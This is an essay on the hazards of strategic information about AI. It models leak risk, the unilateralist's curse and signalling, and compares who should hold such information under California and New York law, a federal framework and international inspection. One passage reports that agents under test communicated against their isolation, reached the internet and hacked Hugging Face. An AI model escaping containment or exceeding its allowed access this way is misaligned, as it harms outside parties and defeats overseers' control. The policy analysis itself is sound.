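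These rates are probably much too low for strategic information about AI. To be generous to the conspirators, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about the surveillance. If only 300 did, the rate would be a hundred times higher. He also counted only leaks that exposed the whole scheme to the public, whereas a hint to one friend at a rival company might be enough to start a race. On the other hand, he studied only secrets that came out, which could make the rates too high. Grimes thinks secrets stay secret mainly because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

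AI companies seem particularly bad at keeping secrets. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected news of capabilities to spread, partly because insiders leak milestones and the industry has a culture of boasting. A small institute may be better at it, but nobody has measured by how much.

The example also assumes that leaks are independent, but they aren't. Suppose the holders keep the information on a shared server that has a 5% chance of a breach. The risk with five holders rises from 9.6% to 14%, and the limit falls from 13 holders to 11. Removing people doesn't reduce the risk from the server. Shared habits, by contrast, can lower the risk in a large group. Suppose the group is equally likely to be one in which nobody leaks or one in which each person leaks with probability 4%. The average is still 2%, but the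 chance of a leak among fifty holders falls from 64% to 43%. For five holders it hardly changes.

The risk also depends on who receives the leak. Information leaked to an outside AI safety organisation helps a competitor only if it is passed on. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI said they had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

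But any leak can make the group lose its source. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that if a government's AI institute mishandles a company's information, the company may stop providing information unless the law requires it. Suppose continued access would have been worth 1.2 in each of the next three years. Losing it would then add 3.6 to the harm from a leak, even if every competitor already knew the secret. With five holders, this raises the expected harm by 0.35, to 0.83.

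### Would competitors have learned it anyway?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) studies this question for AI models that a laboratory could release or withhold. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get an equivalent. If someone finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, the chance that they still lack one after time t is e^(−λt). An immediate release would add the same amount to their chance of having the model or a substitute by then.

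The same reasoning applies to strategic information. Suppose a rival would discover a hidden lead by itself after one year on average. The chance that it still doesn't know is 61% after six months and 25% after about 17 months. The 25% in the example would therefore fit a rival whose next big decision is about 17 months away. If the decision is only six months away, the limit falls from 13 holders to five.

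When a rival could learn of the lead in several ways, the rates add up. If it could expect to hear from a new employee once every two years, from a press leak once every two years and from a product release once a year, it would find out after six months on average. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed employers. Confidentiality agreements don't prevent this, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), because researchers who change jobs take their general expertise and insights with them. This evidence is mostly about technical knowledge, but an engineer who brings a method will usually also know roughly how far ahead the former employer was.

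Publication may help regulators much more than rivals if rivals would soon find out anyway. Suppose rivals would take six months on average to find out on their own, and regulators three years. Publishing now then raises the chance that a rival knows a year from now by 14 percentage points, and the chance that a regulator knows by 72. Commey warns that a result like this doesn't settle the matter, because a release also reaches people who had no other way to get the information and who may do harm. For news of a hidden lead, these might be investors and governments that had not been paying attention. The calculation also assumes that everyone finds out independently, but one newspaper article could inform them all on the same day.

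As information ages, its value for decisions and the harm a leak would do may fall at different speeds. A funder who has already made the grant gains nothing more from the forecast, but its holders can still leak it. If each holder's 2% chance of leaking it is a yearly rate, five holders who keep it for three years have a 26% chance of a leak. Unless competitors learn it some other way, the expected harm would be 1.3, more than the information was worth. The group should therefore try to acquire the information shortly before the decision and delete its records soon afterwards.

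Developers could also publish later or in less detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that they first tell auditors and regulators which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. They could also give only a summary of how they use their computing power. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights about risks widely and reserving the details for trusted technical bodies. As with METR's redacted assessment, though, the summary alone may make a rival hurry.

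### When spread does good

The harm of 20 is an average over different reactions, some of them good. A leak could calm a rival that overestimates its opponent, as the Americans overestimated Germany's bomb programme in 1942. It could also alert people who could prevent an accident. Suppose there is a 70% chance that competitors would hurry, doing harm of 32, and a 30% chance that the news would do good worth 8. The average harm is then 20. If the chance of the good outcome were 60%, the average harm would be 8, and 45 people could safely know. Above 80%, spread would do more good than harm, and the group would have a reason to publish.

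The evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of these chances. The race models give different predictions of what a laggard does when it learns how far behind it is, and human players in the experiment showed only a weak tendency to take more risks. An estimate for one rival could be more reliable than a general one, especially if the group knows what that rival currently believes.

A group can also alert defenders without telling everyone. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* tests the effect of letting a laboratory warn a smaller group of defenders in confidence. In one example, this option cuts the share of public warnings followed by pursuit from 61% to 8%, and warnings reduce the accident risk more than six times as much as they do without it. A group that learns of a danger may therefore do better to tell the people who can repair it than to stay silent or publish. It still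 has to check that none of them works for a competitor.

### The unilateralist's curse

When a release could do either good or harm, well-meaning holders will disagree about it, and any one of them can go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such groups release too much. In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action, such as publishing a finding. Each estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and each person acts if their own estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that somebody acts is:

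P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, and releasing the finding would do harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors. One person deciding alone would release it about one time in six. A group of five would release it 58% of the time, even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone and that person's estimate is usually too high.

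The curse can affect even very harmful releases if enough people could make them. At two standard deviations of harm, each person releases the finding 2.3% of the time, but at least one person in a group of fifty does so 68% of the time. The 2% leak rate in the earlier example could therefore come entirely from honest misjudgements. The curse also applies to acquiring information. If five institutes separately consider whether to investigate a developer, whether anyone does depends on the most optimistic institute.

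Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, faced this choice in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He first decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that Rotblat triggered Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He had correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so his silence might not have delayed the idea for long.

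Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The holders can share their evidence and reasoning, though this may be impossible if sharing is itself dangerous. They can each require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. Or they can let someone else decide, such as an existing institution, one member of the group or a majority. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines the following year.

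For five people, the same model gives these results when the harm or good equals one standard deviation:

| Rule | Chance of a harmful release | Chance of an equally beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The last rule creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the voters first have to know about the finding. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has suggested telling three trusted people about a dangerous idea and then slowly telling more. If each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking the finding, the chance of a leak is 6% with three people, 18% with ten and 45% with thirty, so the consultation should stop early. The group could also describe the finding in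 general terms to people who don't know enough to release it.

People who can't consult anyone can still set a higher bar for acting. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only if they estimate the net benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. This cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 9%, while an equally beneficial one still happens 94% of the time.

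*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse depends on people trusting their own impressions too much. A more careful person would notice that their choice matters only if nobody else releases the finding, which suggests that the others had doubts. In one of its examples, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a release is good. If they all reason this way, each person with a favourable impression releases the finding only about 15% of the time. The group then releases a harmful finding about 43% of the time, instead of 99%. A majority vote would reduce the figure to less than 2%.

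### Do the remedies favour silence?

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among the holders would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem with their proposal and suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that, historically, individuals acting alone may have done more good than harm, perhaps because people were otherwise too deferential.

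*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to conform already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it would mostly slow progress. A commenter on the piece proposed a compromise in which people would form their own opinions but consult others before taking important actions.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the danger depends on whether anything can correct a mistake later. A researcher who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on, because later trials will check for side effects. Extra caution makes sense for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong gives future AI as an example of all three. No later trial could catch a mistaken release of strategic information about AI.

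The objection about silence is stronger inside AI companies than outside them. Employees risk their jobs if they disclose too much, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Asking employees to defer to colleagues would add to the already strong pressure to stay silent. Independent researchers gain attention and funding by publishing first, so for them a vote or a higher standard is more likely to correct a bias toward publishing. In both cases it matters who benefits from secrecy, because, as Bostrom noted in 2011, policies restricting information have often served special interests.

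### What behaviour reveals

The signalling hazard that Bostrom describes is hard to avoid here. Information has decision value only if it changes what somebody does, and competitors may see the change, so the most useful information can be the hardest to hide.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain developer has a hidden lead. An institute with access to that developer then moves its staff from long projects to short ones. If the rival thinks the institute would do this 80% of the time after discovering a lead and 20% of the time otherwise, it should now put the chance of a lead at 50%. If the institute often reorganised for other reasons, and would have done so 60% of the time without a lead, the rival's estimate should rise only to 25%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

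Hiring is easy to observe, since researchers can map movements between AI firms from public professional profiles. Funders often announce their grants, and a regulator that suddenly proposes rules for unreleased models may reveal that it has learned something about them. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can reveal information too, because large bets on a developer's secret plans move the odds, which its competitors can see. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading on one of these markets.

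A group can reveal less through its actions by reviewing its plans on fixed dates, changing them gradually or choosing work that it could justify from public evidence. But these precautions can make the information less useful. If an institute delays its response so long that the decision value falls from 1.2 to 0.6, the limit in the example drops from 13 holders to six. Some actions, such as privately deciding which safety technique to study next, are easier to hide, so technical researchers can probably use sensitive information more discreetly than campaigners or regulators can.

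### Questions to answer before acquiring

1. Which decision could the information change, and who would make it? If nobody can name one, the decision value is zero.
2. Who needs to know for that decision to improve? Each additional holder should add more decision value than expected harm.
3. How long would the holders keep the information, and could one mistake or theft expose all of it? The answers affect the chance of a leak.
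4. What would outsiders see the group do differently? If the action would reveal the finding, the chance of a leak is high even if nobody talks.
5. Could any holder release the information alone? If so, the group should agree on who decides before it learns the answer, because the chance of a leak includes deliberate releases.
6. How else could competitors find out, and would they do so before their next important decision? This determines the chance that a leak matters.
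7. What do competitors believe now, and would the truth make them hurry or relax? This determines whether spread does harm or good.
8. Would a leak end the group's access to its source? If so, the harm includes everything the group would otherwise have learned later.

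## Which organisations should hold such information?

A research group that wants to know about a hidden lead doesn't have to investigate it alone. A regulator, an outside evaluator or some other organisation might make better use of the information or keep it more safely. Five criteria help to compare the candidates:

1. Can it act on the information? A fact has no decision value for a holder that can't change anything.
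2. Can it keep the information? This depends on its staff, its computers and its legal power to refuse requests for documents.
3. Does it gain from a faster race? A holder that does may use the information to hurry.
4. Can anyone hold it to account? Somebody has to be able to notice when it misreads or misuses what it knows.
5. Will others trust it with their secrets? Without this trust, a holder that relies on voluntary cooperation learns little.

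Some of these criteria conflict. A regulator that can fine a developer can act on bad news, but the threat of a fine gives the developer a reason not to volunteer any. And the better an organisation keeps its secrets, the harder it is for outsiders to correct its mistakes.

### Research institutes and outside evaluators

An independent institute can change its own research, advise officials and warn the public, but it can't order a developer to do anything. It has no product to rush, though it competes for attention and funding. Its staff can also leave to found AI companies, as some of Epoch AI's staff did.

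A small nonprofit's computers are probably a weak point. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a scale of five security levels that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The first is enough to stop hobby hackers, and the fifth protects against the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second. A small nonprofit can hardly expect to resist a foreign government better than Google can. But RAND designed the scale for frontier AI programmes, which have to keep huge models on powerful computers. A strategic finding may be a single sentence, so a nonprofit could keep it off its network, and the main danger would then be that someone carelessly mentions it in conversation.

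An outside evaluator such as METR has similar weaknesses but learns much more, because developers show it unpublished information. In return, it gives up some independence. Anthropic could remove the most informative evidence from METR's published assessment, and a developer that disliked an evaluator's conclusions could choose not to invite it back. A law that guaranteed access would make evaluators more independent.

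An evaluator that works with several developers is especially useful, but a theft from it would do more damage than a theft from one developer, because its files show how far apart the developers are. The evaluator could reduce this danger by assigning a separate team to each developer and combining only the teams' conclusions.

### AI companies and their joint bodies

A developer that learns something alarming about its own model can act on it faster than anyone else. Leaving the information with the developer also creates no new risk of a leak. But the developer gains from being first, so it may judge its own risks too leniently, and it would be especially unsuited to holding a competitor's secrets.

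Companies mostly decide what to tell the public about unreleased models. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya expected the gap between internal and public models to widen, because a company whose model speeds up its research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. OpenAI already had a model that could win a gold medal in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months. The public heard about this model, and later about Claude Mythos Preview, partly because such achievements are good publicity.

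Companies also report some failures. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes one from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found an unintended way to communicate. They worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account of the incident, but it could hardly have hidden an attack on another company. It could more easily have hidden an equally serious failure inside its own systems.

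Developers can also share information through a joint body. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. This works well for a software flaw that threatens every member, but less well for a dangerous new capability, because the warning reveals to competitors what the sender's model can do. The body's own analysts could pass on only the defensive advice, but the members would still be paying their salaries. If the companies ever agreed on a common pace of development, an outside evaluator would be a more credible judge of whether they kept to it than a committee of competitors.

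### Reports to California and New York

Two American states have given government offices a right to some of this information. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* place most of their duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

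Both laws require these companies to publish a safety framework and, whenever they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. If a company keeps a model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish a summary, but it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the California bill would have made these assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, later amendments dropped this provision and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

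| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule |
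| Public access to these reports | None | None |
| Reports the law expressly allows the state to pass to other governments | Incident and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Yearly report with anonymised incident data | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The summaries could contain strategic information, for example that an internal model can give expert help with a biological weapon. But neither law requires companies to report the facts that would best reveal a lead, such as when a company expects to finish its next model or how much AI has sped up its research. A company that carries out few assessments also has little to summarise. It must publish a plan for assessing internal risks and can be fined for not following it, so how much it has to summarise depends largely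 on how demanding the plan is.

Both laws define a frontier model by computing power alone. A company with a more efficient training method could build a very capable model below the threshold, and the reporting duties wouldn't cover it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow the incident rules are. An incident counts if loss of control or theft of a model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a hacking test, and lawyers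 could argue about whether that was deception. OpenAI may have reported the attack to California anyway, but outsiders can't check because the reports are confidential.

Both states must restrict the internal-use reports to staff who need them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* already offers a secure portal for filing. New York is still building its office, which made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A small staff can keep secrets more easily than a large one, but it may not recognise an alarming summary. New York can charge developers for the office's costs, so it should be able to hire specialists.

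Neither law gives these offices the power to halt a model because it looks dangerous. New York's office can write further reporting rules, and in both states the attorney general can sue for fines, but otherwise the offices can do little more than alert others. California's list of reports that officials may pass on omits the internal-use summaries. The first office to hear about a dangerous internal model may therefore have no clear way to tell the federal government.

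Narayan suggests that New York could share its reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states that don't require such reports, but a single breach of the platform could expose everything on it.

California also protects some whistleblowers. Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The provision doesn't mention journalists or research institutes, so it wouldn't obviously protect someone who gave confidential information to an outside safety organisation, as OpenAI accused its three dismissed researchers of doing.

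### The federal framework

The United States government has asked for earlier access to models than the states have. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. The government has also shown that it can act on what it learns. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

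The Trump administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, which Allen (2026) wrote on the nonprofit's behalf. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been "very partly" revealed.

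Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both schemes. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages of records it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged discussions between officials. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

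The good reasons for keeping a developer's test results from its rivals don't justify keeping the rules secret. A rival would not learn who was ahead by reading how many days of access the government gets. Some passages might reveal which capabilities officials fear most, but the government could remove those and release the rest. Without the partners' names, outsiders can't tell whether any of them develops AI. If one does, it could learn from early access that a competitor is ahead.

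The government also has a stake in the race. Delaney and Acharya argue that officials are "flying blind" and should require companies to reveal more about their internal models. But they also call these models America's greatest technological advantage and want to help the government win the AI race. An official who shares that aim might respond to news of an American lead by trying to extend it. Governments also leak information. In July 2025, a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to the AI company xAI.

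Specialised institutes are better placed than political offices to judge the information. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ people who can test a model themselves. Delaney and Acharya want the American centre to extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development. Such an institute can warn ministers or regulators without running the policy itself, which should make companies more willing to cooperate. But if its government starts using the results to favour one company, the others have good reason to stop cooperating.

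### Confidential reports to defenders

A government office can share reports as well as store them. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a system of coordinated disclosure for AI capabilities that could be used for both good and harm. Anyone who found such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies best able to prepare defences. Software researchers already do something similar when they report a flaw privately so that the software's maker can fix it before criminals discover it.

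Current practice only partly matches this proposal. Anthropic sent details of unrepaired flaws privately to the people who could repair them, but it publicly announced the model that found the flaws. The states' incident rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they don't require officials to tell defenders. GOLD EAGLE may be closer to what O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but outsiders can't judge this while its terms are secret.

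In the earlier example from *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a private channel cut the share of public warnings followed by pursuit from 61% to 8%, even though the channel reached fewer defenders. A laboratory that finds a danger gains 4 from a public warning or 3.75 from a confidential one, before subtracting the effort of preparing the warning. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if a rival speeds up in response, so it prefers to report confidentially if it expects the rival to speed up after more than 0.25/3, or about 8%, of public warnings.

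The rival ends up speeding up at exactly this rate. If it sped up more often, all advanced laboratories would report confidentially, and a public warning would then give the rival no reason to hurry. If it sped up less often, they would all report publicly, and the rival would do better to speed up every time. At 8%, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially.

Laboratories also become more willing to report. Advanced ones disclose 31% of their dangerous findings instead of 18%, and others 33% instead of 28%. The effects on accidents, including a case with only the confidential channel, are:

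| Available channels | Accidents per 10,000 projects, compared with no warnings |
|---|---|
| Public only | 2.4 fewer |
| Confidential only | 12.5 fewer |
| Both | 15.9 fewer |

These figures assume that the private channel never leaks. In the example, a confidential report cuts the accident risk by 2 percentage points, while a rival that hears of the report and speeds up adds 4. The confidential channel alone would therefore still lower the risk if fewer than half of its reports leaked, provided laboratories kept using it, though they would probably stop reporting well before leaks reached that level. Nobody knows how closely real defences or rivals match these numbers, but the example shows that a private channel can be worth having even if it isn't perfectly secure.

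Compulsory reports also have the advantage of revealing less to rivals than voluntary ones. If every large developer must file a summary every three months, a rival learns nothing from seeing one filed. Ding also recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep compulsory, confidential records of evaluations, so that analysts could compare what companies found with what they published.

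### States that watch each other

Regulators can demand reports from domestic companies, but governments usually have to spy to learn about foreign programmes. Some strategists think this kind of information makes the world safer.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it produce an AI that could dominate that power or escape control. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to attempt such a project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It describes escalating responses, beginning with spying on a developer's messages and devices. A state could then secretly degrade training, launch open cyberattacks on data centres, bomb the centres or their power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

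A state that threatens to slow down a rival's AI development needs information about it, which reverses the usual worry about strategic information. In the race models, a state that learns of a rival's progress can respond only by changing its own pace or precautions. Here it can slow the rival down, but the threat deters nobody if the state can't tell when to carry it out. Before an attempt to build a dominant AI succeeds, the state has to distinguish it from a data centre that runs chatbots.

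The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't observe each other's progress reliably enough for this. The difficulty is worse when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that its opponent's spies notice 80% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 70% of their alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly be attacking harmless projects. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would make about 81% of alarms correct.

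Hendrycks and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections so that states needn't rely on spying alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed planes over one another's territory to check for hidden deployments. They also suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only whether it was keeping to the agreed limits, without revealing how the site worked. Both sides would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI.

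Hendrycks and colleagues point out that covert sabotage of a training run is easier to disguise because the results of training are hard to predict even without errors. The same uncertainty could make an innocent failure look like an attack, so a government that expected sabotage might retaliate for it.

Deterrence is therefore a better argument for inspections than for giving all such information to intelligence agencies. These agencies are the only realistic source of information on a hostile country's secret projects, and their governments can act on what they find. But they work for one side, outsiders can rarely check their estimates, and no rival would willingly tell them anything. During the missile gap controversy, the US Air Force also stood to gain from its own alarming estimates.

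An international body would have less reason to favour one side, and its inspectors would need to report only whether a state had kept its promises. But states could withdraw their consent to inspections, and the body could then lose access just when its findings mattered most. The United States, for example, left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

### The case against secret holders

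Confidential reporting keeps some information from competitors, but it also gives whoever holds that information power over everyone who lacks it. An agency that alone knows which company is ahead could favour that company with contracts, or press it to serve the government's purposes. It could also release only the figures that supported its budget. Even a well-meaning agency would win arguments more easily by citing evidence that its critics couldn't see.

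Mistakes also last longer in secret. Suppose each person who reads an estimate has a 10% chance of spotting a serious error in it, and the same 2% chance of leaking it as in the earlier example:

| Readers | Chance that somebody spots the error | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |

If a mistaken estimate could start a race or a war, it may be better for an organisation to show it to twenty readers than to five. Choosing readers with different views can make it more likely that someone catches a mistake, because colleagues who share the same assumptions tend to miss the same mistakes. The organisation could also show reviewers the method and evidence without naming the developer.

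Secrecy should also end at some point. Both state laws let companies remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from the documents they publish. The companies have to describe and justify what they removed and keep the originals for five years, which lets investigators check them later. Neither law sets a date for opening the confidential reports. Information about a six-month lead will probably be of little use to a rival after two or three years, so officials could publish most of the strategic content by then and remove any technical details that were still dangerous. Companies would know that historians and journalists would eventually compare their private reports with their public statements.

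As critics of secrecy argue, an organisation that holds such information should never be the only judge of its own performance. Publishing everything at once is one remedy, but a legislature can also question the organisation in private, a court can review what it withholds, and a second evaluator can examine the same evidence. The federal framework has so far not met a much easier requirement, because the public can't read its rules.

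### What should stay with independent researchers

Independent researchers don't need a company's secrets for most of their work on strategy. They can forecast from public evidence, collect data on computing power and study how competitors respond to news. They can also design better ways to measure AI's effect on research, test them on released models and share them with evaluators who have more access. They publish their reasoning, so others can correct it.

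Outside researchers also have to check the official holders' work. Tadepalli had no access to Anthropic but still found a good reason to question METR's explanation of the company's speed-up. Regulators and evaluators will make similar mistakes, and people who don't depend on them for access or funding are freer to point the mistakes out. Outsiders can only do this if the official holders publish their methods and as much evidence as they safely can.

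An independent group that discovers one AI developer is secretly ahead should usually report this to an evaluator or regulator that can check it, and otherwise tell only people who can fix a danger it reveals. But if the official body holding the information is hiding a serious danger, a researcher or journalist may be the only person willing to expose it, so no scheme should give official bodies a monopoly on such information.

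Independent researchers without access to companies' secrets may study outdated models or repeat safety work that a company has already done in private. A group of developers could let some of these researchers into a shared research programme if they agreed to confidentiality and promised not to compete. Academics might not join, because their careers depend on publishing, and every new member could leak information. But such a programme would suit technical safety questions, where seeing current models helps a lot and researchers don't need to know which company is ahead.

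The table compares the candidates. The best arrangement would divide the information among them. Regulators and government AI institutes would receive compulsory reports, outside evaluators would compare developers, and an international body would check whether states keep their agreements with each other.

| Holder | Can it act? | Can it keep the information? | Does it gain from a faster race? | Can anyone hold it to account? | Will others trust it? |
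|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent institutes | Through research and advice | Few staff, but modest security | Little | Yes, for published work | Some insiders will |
| Outside evaluators | Through findings and warnings | Few staff, but an attractive target | Little, if they hold no shares | Partly, because developers can redact evidence | Yes, on the developers' terms |
| AI companies | Yes, on their own models | Poorly | Yes | Partly, through fines and publicity | Competitors won't |
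| Industry bodies | If their members agree | Poorly, because the members compete | Their members do | Mainly to their members | For shared threats |
| State regulators | Through fines and new rules | Legal protection, but little experience | Little | By courts and legislatures | Companies must report |
| Government AI institutes | Through tests and advice | Probably better than a small nonprofit | If their government wants to win | By ministers and legislatures | While they stay discreet |
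| Intelligence agencies | Through their governments | Usually, but spies do get in | Often, because they serve one side | Barely | Rival states won't |
| An international body | With its members' consent | Uncertain, with staff from many states | Little | By its members | If inspections reveal little |
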